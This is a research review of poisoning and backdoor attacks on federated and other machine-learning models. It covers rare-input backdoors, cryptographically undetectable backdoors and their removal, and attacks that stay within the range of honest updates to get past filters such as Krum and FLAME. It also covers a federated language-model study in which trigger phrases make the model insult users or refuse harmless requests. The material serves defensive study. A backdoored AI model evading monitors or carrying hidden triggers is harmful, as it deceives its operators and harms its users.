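Separating 1s from 7s was the only task with far more examples than features, and the only one that the attack hardly affected. This fits the dimension argument, but the number of features can't be the whole explanation. When the classifier had to tell all ten digits apart using the same 784 features, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter. The 1s and 7s are also unusually easy to separate, which gives the attacker less opportunity to cause errors.

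The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not. Older attacks that ignored the filters all failed against them. Filtering therefore makes it harder for a careless or badly informed attacker to succeed, but an attacker who knows the system can still do serious damage.

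### Backdoors on rare inputs

Some backdoors are hard to detect because they affect inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied such backdoors in *Attack of the Tails*, using inputs that a model would normally classify correctly. One made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of these planes, so testing the model's accuracy on it would not reveal the backdoor, and few honest clients are likely to have examples that would undo it.

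Wang and colleagues prove a theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make an unpoisoned model give a wrong answer. If changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ can make the model give the attacker's labels on a set of rare inputs, the attacker can get the same labels without changing the inputs, by altering the weights $W$ of one layer to $W'$. The size of the alteration is at most

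$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\rho_{\min}}$$

where $N$ is the number of rare inputs and $\rho_{\min}$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 rare inputs and $\rho_{\min} = 2$, for example, the bound is 0.5.

The proof is a version of the dimension argument. The new weights must give the same result as before on every ordinary example and the attacker's result on every rare one. These requirements form a system of linear equations with infinitely many solutions, and the proof uses the smallest.

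The theorem assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and weights of limited size. It also assumes that no example's activations in the chosen layer are a linear combination of the others'. If the layer receives 512 numbers, this last assumption can hold for at most 512 examples, counting ordinary and rare ones together, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that small, precise changes can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't prove this for a model trained on a dataset of normal size.

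Wang and colleagues also give two results on detection. They show that checking whether a ReLU network agrees with the correct labelling function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. They also construct a pair of functions that differ only in a region so small that a gradient-based search would almost certainly never reach it. This second result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a cube. In the proof sketch, the functions differ where the average coordinate is at least one half, which is half the cube and therefore not a small region, but a higher threshold fixes this. With 784 coordinates and a threshold of three quarters, the region is less than one part in $10^{42}$ of the cube.

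Both results are about finding the backdoor in a finished model. Filtering updates in federated learning is easier, because the filter only has to detect that an update is unusual, not determine what it does. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so the backdoors attackers actually plant may be easier to find.

The experiments are more directly relevant to filters. In the main tests, the attacker took part in one round out of ten. When the attacker kept its model within a chosen distance of the shared one, the backdoor got past norm bounding, Krum, a variant of Krum that accepts several updates, and a robust average. Krum sometimes helped the attacker by choosing the poisoned update and ignoring the honest ones. An attacker who only poisoned data, without controlling the distance, got past norm bounding and the robust average but not Krum.

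These backdoors worked with only 0.5% to 1% of clients hostile, far below the 45% in the AutoAdapt tests. They were weaker when honest clients also had correctly labelled pictures of the planes, but they still worked fairly well when honest clients held half of those pictures. Later defences have done better, including FLAME, which largely stopped a backdoor on rare inputs in its designers' tests.

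### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) go further in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and prove that some backdoors are undetectable. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. For example, the company might train a model to approve or reject loans for a bank, then secretly sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval. The bank can examine the model using any efficient computation, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

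How much the customer can see makes a large difference. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes a black-box examiner, who can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs, from a white-box examiner, who also sees every parameter and all the training data.

For the black-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to add a backdoor to an existing model. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered models differ.

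This backdoor works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. But an examiner who could read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a backdoor of this type for image classifiers and found that its main drawback was the computing time spent checking signatures.

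The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, in which training adjusts only the final layer. The model computes random features of the input $x$, each of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big)$$

where $g$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. Training then finds a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the label. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly but draws the vectors $g$ from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the expression in brackets by about one half for every feature. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every feature changes sign, and so does the label.

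To detect the backdoor, the customer would have to tell the altered random vectors from normal ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on the assumption that detecting a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard.

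If these assumptions hold, the adversarial dilemma doesn't exist for this attacker. Any metric that the customer can compute efficiently from the finished model will look the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. Adding more such metrics can't help, because the proof covers all of them. A practical weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees an input both with and without the key can find the key by subtracting one from the other, and can then use it on any other input.

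The result is much less threatening in federated learning. A hostile client doesn't choose the model's initial random numbers, and the server receives an update from it in every round it joins. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably be detectable with white-box access, because existing methods can find the traces it leaves. The theorem shows that attackers don't always have to choose between damage and stealth, but it doesn't show that a federated client can avoid the trade-off.

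The white-box framework also covers few of the models that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it needs a network with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers arbitrary networks, but it relies on a cryptographic technique for making programs unreadable, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as far from practical. That paper studies deep networks under a stricter definition, which requires that even a detector with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the idea to modern image classifiers, and points out that several earlier constructions had only evaded selected defences in tests and had no proof covering all defences.

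### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. FLAME's length limit and noise already work this way, because they apply whether or not its filter finds anything suspicious. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

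Simpler methods can fail against a determined attacker. A customer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs and further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A customer might well become suspicious of a model that never changes, however. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

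The 2024 paper starts from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 indirectly, we can pick a random number, such as 80. The program adds 80 to 37 to get 17, subtracts 80 from 45 to get 65, and adds these results to get 82. The chance that all three answers are correct is about $0.85^3$, or 61%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

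A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. For a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their outputs to the suspicious input. Suppose the correct function is $2x+1$ and the attacker has made the model return −50 at $x = 3$. The model still returns 11 at $x = 5$ and 17 at $x = 8$. The line through these points has slope 2, so it gives the correct value of 7 at $x = 3$. The defender repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median of the results.

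The attacker can't prevent this by corrupting the area around the chosen input, because the defender queries the model on inputs from the whole range. The attacker would have to corrupt a large share of them, and ordinary accuracy tests would expose the model. The defense needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features.

However, extending the line magnifies small errors. With $n$ features, the basic method guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the right one only if the model is usually within $\delta/20n$. For 100 features and an answer within 1, the model would have to be accurate to 0.0005 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification when the noise in the true labels is harmless. They also extend the method to polynomials, where the errors grow much faster.

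They also give a method that produces an entire clean model when the inputs are yes-or-no features and the labels depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns, as in small decision trees. The defender uses the suspicious model only to find out which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each one on clean data, so the attacker's choices don't affect the result.

None of these methods requires the defender to trust the model. The model must be accurate on average, but the defender can check this with a modest number of labelled examples. The methods also assume that the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a combination of a few simple patterns, and that the inputs follow a known distribution, usually a uniform one. The defender can't always check these assumptions, but some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that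 no method can remove backdoors securely for every possible distribution of data. They don't claim that photographs or text meet their conditions, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.

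## How differences among honest participants leave room for attack

A filter has to decide which clients to accept, unlike a method that removes backdoors without finding them. This is difficult because honest clients differ. One phone may hold mostly pictures of food and another mostly pictures of children. Even clients with similar data compute slightly different updates, because each trains on random batches. A filter that is too strict would reject honest clients, so it has to accept a range of updates, and an attacker who stays within that range can still do harm.

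Attackers can also shift the average more than honest clients do while staying within that range, because they can all deviate in the same direction. Honest clients deviate in many directions, so their deviations largely cancel in the average.

### The largest deviation that still looks honest

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this into an untargeted attack. The attacker first trains honestly on the clients it controls to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across all clients. Its clients then send $\mu + z\sigma$ for every parameter, with $z$ as large as the defence allows.

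Suppose the server takes the median of 50 clients, 24 of them hostile. The attackers control the median if at least two honest clients lie further out than they do. Baruch and colleagues set $z$ to 1.75, because about 4% of normally distributed values exceed it. This choice is slightly optimistic, since 4% of the 26 honest clients is only about one client. In their experiments, they used a $z$ of at most 1.5.

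Krum can select the same malicious updates. Every honest update has some parameters far from the mean, while a malicious update is off by a moderate amount in every parameter, so its total distance from the other updates can be smaller than an honest update's. The attackers also send identical updates, and the zero distances between them lower their Krum scores further.

On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients hostile and $z = 1$, it lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then takes their trimmed mean. It lost only 28% under plain averaging, because the honest clients diluted the shift. Plain averaging is still a poor defence, since a single client can control the result.

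Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors this way, keeping each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. When 24% of clients were hostile, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 81% and 95% under the three defences, but 7% under plain averaging. Main-task accuracy under the defences fell by four to eight percentage points, which an operator training a model for a new task might not notice.

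Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, define the honest range by distances between whole updates. Their attacker starts from the average honest update $\bar{u}$ and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction $p$, for example the reverse of $\bar{u}$. In the attack they call Min-Max, the malicious update $u_m$ may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

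$$u_m = \bar{u} + \gamma p, \qquad \max_i \lVert u_m - u_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies this. A stricter version, Min-Sum, limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest updates to the largest such sum for any honest update.

These limits are looser than they seem when the model is large. Suppose every honest update lies at a distance $r$ from the average and the deviations are perpendicular to each other, as random directions in many dimensions nearly are. Any two honest updates are then $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. An attacker who moves a distance $r$ in another perpendicular direction is also $r\sqrt{2}$ from every honest update, so the attack passes. With a million parameters and deviations spread evenly over all directions, an honest client typically moves only about $r/1000$ in the attacker's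 chosen direction. The attacker therefore moves about a thousand times as far in that direction as a typical honest client. Real deviations are less evenly spread, so the true advantage is smaller.

The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by on CIFAR-10. The attackers made up 20% of clients and knew neither the server's rule nor the honest clients' updates. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates.

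| Rule on the server | Accuracy without attack (%) | Loss under $\mu + z\sigma$ | Loss under Min-Max | Loss under Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Knowing the server's rule often helped the attacker surprisingly little. An attack designed for the median caused a loss of 39.1 points, about the same as Min-Sum, and one designed for Multi-Krum caused a loss of 35.3. Krum was an exception, with a loss of 43.1 points.

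Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also varied how unevenly the data were distributed, and every attack they tested did more damage as the clients' data became more different. The pattern has exceptions, such as Krum on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client holds one person's writing. Min-Max barely affected Krum there, although it cut accuracy under Multi-Krum from 86.6% to about 7%. Honest updates on FEMNIST differ so much that Min-Max's malicious updates lie far from most of them. Krum picks one central update, so it does not select the malicious ones. However, Krum's accuracy was only 69.3% even without an attack.

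A defence can leave attackers less room by looking for the direction their updates share. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, DnC, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the most damaging attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points under DnC and by 36.8 points under the best older rule, even though the attacks included one designed specifically against DnC. On FEMNIST, they report a clear improvement only against attackers who could not see the honest updates. One would expect this if honest clients with unusual data also create directions of high variance.

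### An error that no server can avoid

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that part of the problem has no solution. When one client's update looks very different from the rest, a server that sees only the updates cannot tell whether the client is hostile or is honest and holds valuable data that nobody else has.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and each client's loss is $\tfrac12(w - c)^2$, where $c$ is the value that suits its data. Of 20 clients, 18 report $c = 0$ and two report $c = 10$. If all 20 are honest, the best model for them is the average, $w = 1$. If the two unusual clients are hostile, the best model for the honest ones is $w = 0$. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must produce the same $w$, which will be off by at least 0.5 in at least one case no matter how long it trains.

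The general result depends on the attacker share $\delta$ and on $\zeta^2$, a bound on the average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training algorithm, there is a case in which the final model $w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \ge C\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients and $C$ is a constant. The gradient would be zero at the best model, so the inequality says how far from it the server can be forced to stop. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\zeta^2$ is 9, which makes $\delta\zeta^2$ equal to 0.9, and the smallest squared error the server can guarantee is 0.25. If the unusual clients reported 20 instead of 10, both numbers would be four times larger.

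The theorem covers the worst case and does not translate directly into lost accuracy or backdoor accuracy. It also assumes that the server learns about the data only from the clients, so a server with good data of its own, as in FLTrust, could do better.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that large models can often fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero during training, so the honest updates become more alike and leave the attacker less room. The model can reach the optimum if the attacker share is small enough relative to the remaining differences. They think this holds in most realistic settings. It seems less likely for a task such as word prediction, where two people may continue the same sentence differently and no model can fit both perfectly.

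An attacker can exploit differences among honest clients without sending anything unusual. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the hostile clients copy one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. They tested this on MNIST with 5 of 25 clients hostile. When each honest client held examples of only one or a few digits, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, compared with 92.7% under plain averaging. When the data were evenly distributed, accuracy stayed above 90% under all three rules.

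A filter that judges each update separately cannot stop this attack without also rejecting the honest client that the attackers copied. A server could look for duplicates, as FoolsGold in effect does, but the attackers could make their copies slightly different, and the honest client would still look like one of them.

### How small shifts add up

A deviation small enough to pass the filter may do little in one round, but training lasts for many rounds. Suppose 2 of 20 clients each deviate by 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction every time. The average shifts by

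$$\frac{2 \times 1.5}{20} = 0.15$$

standard deviations per round, or 15 over 100 rounds. The random deviations of the 18 honest clients also move the average, by about $\sqrt{18}/20 = 0.21$ per round, but they partly cancel. Over 100 rounds their typical total grows by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, to about 2.1. The attack and the noise are equally large after two rounds, and after 100 rounds the attack is seven times larger.

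This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the drift, but in practice honest clients train from the shifted model and tend to pull it back. If each honest update reversed 10% of the accumulated shift, the 18 honest clients would reverse 9% per round, and the drift would level off where the two effects balance, at $0.15/0.09$, or about 1.7. The attack therefore works best in directions that honest training hardly corrects. Baruch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with plain averaging was close to this example, with a shift of 0.2 standard deviations per round, and the correction was evidently too weak to keep the model from losing 28% of its accuracy.

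Attackers can also waste effort by pushing the model in different directions from round to round. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how often two earlier attacks reversed the sign of a parameter's change from one round to the next. One attack reversed at least 35% of the signs in every round. The other reversed about 10% for roughly the first 1,000 rounds and did serious damage, but it later reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

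In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down and keeps those signs throughout training. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction is harmful, because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. To estimate what sizes of change look normal, the attacker uses the way the shared model moved in the previous round. If the model isn't drifting in the chosen direction, the server has probably been rejecting the attacker's updates, so the attacker sends smaller ones.

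Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a tenth of them each round. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. The Min-Max attacker could see every honest client's update, while the PoisonedFL attacker saw only the shared model.

| Rule on the server | No attack (%) | Min-Max (%) | PoisonedFL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
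| Plain average | 65.8 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Norm bounding | 65.0 | 37.1 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3 | 55.2 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 51.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 65.2 | 65.8 | 11.2 |
| FLAME | 62.5 | 62.7 | 19.9 |

FLTrust and FLAME stopped Min-Max completely but not PoisonedFL, which is strong evidence that testing defences against attacks without a consistent direction makes them look more effective than they are. FLAME did better on a dataset of purchase records, where PoisonedFL reduced accuracy only from 87.8% to 71.9%.

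Honest variation doesn't explain all of PoisonedFL's success. The attack did about as well when the data were evenly distributed, whereas the older attacks became weaker. Under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, attackers who kept the same signs but sent implausibly large updates did about as much damage as those who chose plausible sizes. These rules limit an update's influence but don't remove it, so the attacker needs persistence more than stealth. Plausible sizes mattered against defences that reject whole updates, such as Multi-Krum.

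The attack needs many clients. Adding fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues argue that attackers can simulate phones in software, which is much easier than taking over real ones. Still, for a service with as many clients as Gboard, 5% would be about 50 million fake phones.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about accumulation to defences in general. It distinguishes hard boundaries, beyond which the server discards an update, from soft ones, beyond which the server gradually reduces the update's weight. In both cases, the attacker repeatedly submits updates near the edge of what the server accepts in order to move the centre.

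### Defences that remember earlier rounds

A server could look for persistence if attackers rely on it, but FLDetector, one of the defences Xie and colleagues tested, treats consistency from round to round as a sign that a client is honest. It assumes that a client's honest updates all come from the same data, while malicious ones are invented. PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent, so FLDetector failed, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%.

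Xie and colleagues then tried the opposite approach, a detector that counted how often each client reversed the sign of a parameter's change between rounds. Honest clients often do this but PoisonedFL's clients never do, so the detector identified the fake clients accurately. However, when the attackers reversed a random selection of less than a tenth of the signs each round and kept the reversed changes tiny, detection accuracy dropped to zero and the attack still ruined the model.

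A client's history can still be useful, as FedMAST's drift score showed. But it can't fully resolve the ambiguity described by Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, because an honest client with unusual data will also keep pushing the model in an unusual direction.

Using information from earlier rounds can also make honest clients' updates more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out the randomness of individual batches. This narrows the range of updates the server has to accept, but it can't remove the differences that come from the clients' data.

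### What strictness costs honest clients

When data are uneven, a strict filter tends to remove honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested this by giving each of 20 clients a random selection of the CIFAR-10 classes in random proportions, so some clients had no examples of some classes. As in their other tests, 9 clients were hostile and poisoned 10% of their data. The shared model's main-task accuracy before the attack was 36.5%.

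| Rule on the server | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 38.7 | 77.4 |
| Norm bounding | 37.8 | 75.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.0 | 76.4 |
| Median | 17.0 | 52.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 18.1 | 89.6 |
| FoolsGold | 37.0 | 76.0 |
| FLTrust | 26.8 | 81.6 |
| FLAME | 25.1 | 79.2 |
| MESAS | 37.5 | 2.4 |

With no defence, the same attack had reached only 43% backdoor accuracy on even data, so uneven data made the backdoor easier to plant as well as harder to detect. Several defences hurt the main task and strengthened the backdoor. Multi-Krum, for example, halved main-task accuracy and raised backdoor accuracy by 12 points, presumably because it mostly kept hostile clients.

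MESAS did far better than the other defenses. Krauß and Dmitrienko report similar results early in training and when the server drew 20 clients from 100. But the attackers in this test made no special effort to match the six metrics MESAS checks. Matching them should be easier when data is uneven, because honest clients' values are more spread out. The test therefore shows that MESAS can tell an ordinary backdoor from unusual data, but not how it would handle an adaptive attacker in the same conditions.

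MESAS also can't have accepted exactly the 11 honest clients, because averaging them alone gave a main-task accuracy of 32.5% and a backdoor accuracy of 12.7%, both worse than the results under MESAS. MESAS probably rejected some honest clients whose data would have made the model worse. Rejecting them happened to help in that round, but clients who are always rejected will end up with a model that doesn't suit them.

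FLTrust has a less visible drawback. Krauß and Dmitrienko found that it gave most clients, including honest ones, weights between 0.001 and 0.03, and they argue that this slows training. A server could avoid the slowdown by rescaling the weights to add up to one, but that wouldn't help clients with a weight of zero. When the attackers adapted their final layer to look honest, FLTrust gave zero weight to 7 of the 11 honest clients and more weight to the malicious updates than to the honest ones. Backdoor accuracy remained low, but the defence no longer distinguished honest clients from malicious ones.

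The median can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. If half the clients send values near 1 and the other half near −1, the average is about 0, but the median is close to one of the extremes. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. With 20 honest clients holding different digits, accuracy was 98.8% under plain averaging and 80.4% under the median. They note that models trained with the failing rules had learned only the two or three most common digits, so the loss of accuracy fell entirely on the clients with rare data.

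In Xie and colleagues' tests without an attack, the defenses reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, the median and FLTrust each came within one percentage point of plain averaging. On the purchase records, plain averaging reached 91.3%, the median 83.3% and FLTrust 78.6%. Xie and colleagues had divided those records evenly, but each client had only 150 of them to cover 100 classes, so honest updates probably still differed a lot by chance.

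Averaging clients' updates in small groups before filtering can reduce the loss of accuracy. In Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, the server puts clients into random groups of two, averages each group's updates and applies the median or Krum to the averages. This raised accuracy under the median from 80.4% to 95.6% with no attackers, and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. The averages are more uniform than the individual updates, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, up to 5 of the 13 groups could be hostile, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to as much as 38%.

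### Setting the threshold as a game

The server has to choose how much honest variation to accept, and an adaptive attacker then responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before moving. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) models federated poisoning this way, with the server as leader and an attacker who controls several clients as follower. The attacker also has more information, since both players see the shared model but only the attacker knows which clients are hostile.

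The leader solves such a game by working out the attacker's best response to each possible threshold, then picking the threshold that gives the best outcome. Suppose 2 of 20 clients are hostile, honest values follow a normal distribution, and the server rejects anything more than $\tau$ standard deviations from the honest mean. The attackers' best response is to send exactly $\tau$. Suppose also that the server's total loss is the resulting shift in the average plus half the share of honest clients it rejects.

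| Threshold $\tau$ | Honest clients rejected (%) | Shift in the average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 31.7 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best of these thresholds is 2, but the attackers still have some influence at that setting. Tightening the threshold has diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 0.5 halves the deviation available to attackers but reduces the shift only from 0.14 to 0.11, because the server also loses nearly half of the remaining honest clients, which dilute the attack.

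A server would choose a poor threshold if it ignored how attackers respond. If past attackers had sent a value of 3, it might set the threshold just below 3, expecting to remove them with almost no downside. The next attackers would then send a slightly smaller value. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) treats fixed and adaptive attackers differently. Against attackers with fixed methods, a server can train its defence on a mixture of known attacks, weighted by how often each has occurred. Against adaptive attackers, it has to look for an equilibrium that takes their response into account.

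*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) studies a similar threshold outside federated learning, for a system that collects reports from machines it doesn't trust. The threshold can't go below twice the largest honest error, because two honest reports may differ by that much if their errors are in opposite directions. The attacker earns a reward only if the system accepts its report, so it has a reason to stay within the threshold.

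The result depends heavily on whether the model includes the cost to honest clients. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), the two sides move at the same time. The attacker chooses a poisoning level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the server chooses a strictness $\lambda$, and the attacker's gain is approximately proportional to

$$(R + \theta)\rho - \lambda\rho^2$$

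where $R$ is the client's reputation and $\theta$ is a constant in the similarity score. More poison does more harm but lowers the weight that the server gives the update, so the attacker's best level is $(R+\theta)/2\lambda$, or 1 if that is smaller. With $R + \theta = 1.4$, a strictness of 1 would hold the attacker to 0.7. The server's best choice in this model is always the maximum strictness, which suggests that strictness costs it nothing. The evidence from uneven data makes that hard to accept for a real service.

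Keeping the threshold secret may only delay an attacker who takes part in many rounds. The server has to send the shared model to its clients, and changes in the model reveal which updates got through. PoisonedFL already uses this information to adjust the size of its updates. *StratFL* (2026) models the situation as a repeated game in which neither the operator nor the attacker sees the other's decisions. Each side forms beliefs from what it can observe, and a parameter sets how much the attacker values staying hidden relative to doing damage.

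## What adaptation costs attackers in recent tests

Game models assume how much an attacker must sacrifice for stealth and work out how each side should respond. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the actual sacrifice. An attacker may lose backdoor accuracy or main-task accuracy, or may need more computing time, control of more clients, or more poisoned documents. The results vary widely, partly because few of the studies tested an attacker who was seriously trying to evade the defence.

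### Using fewer attackers or less poison

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in federated learning of large language models. Ten clients fine-tuned a shared model of about seven billion parameters by training a much smaller set of added parameters. Up to four clients were malicious. In the main tests, each malicious client poisoned half of its data so that a trigger phrase would cause behavior such as insulting the user or refusing a harmless request.

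Their defence, also called FedGraph, checks for clients whose updates are too similar. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and removes clients whose positions are unusual. In two examples, each of the four malicious clients had three links. The six honest clients had five links each in one example and none in the other.

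An attacker could therefore try to hide by using fewer clients. The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger. The row for four clients comes from the main tests on insults.

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Backdoor accuracy, plain average (%) | Malicious updates caught by FedGraph (%) | Backdoor accuracy, FedGraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 32 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 37.9 | 65 | 6.8 |
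| 4 | 68.1 | 96 | 0 |

A lone attacker usually escaped detection, probably because it had no links and so looked just like an honest client with none. But its backdoor barely worked even without a defence, largely because averaging dilutes a single client's update.

Poisoning less data was an even worse trade-off for the attacker. Cutting the poisoned share of the data from 80% to 20% lowered backdoor accuracy under plain averaging from 74.8% to 28.3%, but lowered the share of malicious updates that FedGraph caught only from 94% to 87%. (The paper's text gives 38.3% for the lower backdoor accuracy, but its individual results average 28.3%.) The attacker also couldn't make up for weak poison by enlarging its updates, because doubling them made the model repeat meaningless text.

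The one clear exception was a test with three malicious clients and a trigger based on the current date. FedGraph detected only 17% of the malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy was 34%, about the same as with no defence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers face a dilemma, but the attackers they tested only scaled the attack down. None trained the malicious updates to be less similar to each other, which is the obvious way to evade a defence based on similarity. They note that constrain-and-scale, the weighted-loss attack, often ruins language models in this setting. That could be because damage and stealth really do conflict, or only because researchers haven't yet adapted the method to these models.

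The models also seem to have worked poorly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a working model of this size usually scores around 10 or lower on ordinary prose. These models scored 353 under FedGraph and more than 250,000 under plain averaging, which makes it hard to tell how much the attacks reduced main-task performance.

### Backdoors that stand out when they work

Vertical federated learning combines data that different organizations hold about the same people. An insurer might hold the labels it wants to predict, such as whether a customer is high-risk, while a hospital and a fitness-tracker maker hold useful data about that customer. Each partner turns its data into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends it to the insurer, whose model combines the embeddings to make a prediction. A malicious partner can plant a backdoor during training and trigger it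 later by sending an altered embedding.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested nine published backdoor attacks on five realistic datasets and on CIFAR-10. The main tests involved two to 16 partners, one of which was the attacker. All nine attacks rely on information that a partner wouldn't normally have, such as labelled examples of the attacker's target class.

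The test measured stealth by scoring how unusual each embedding looked and calculating how well the score separated poisoned samples from clean ones. The measure of separation, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample looks more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one. A score that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0. The ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time.

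This pattern fits a trade-off between success and stealth for attackers. A version of the score computed without labels gave almost the same results, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct labels to use it.

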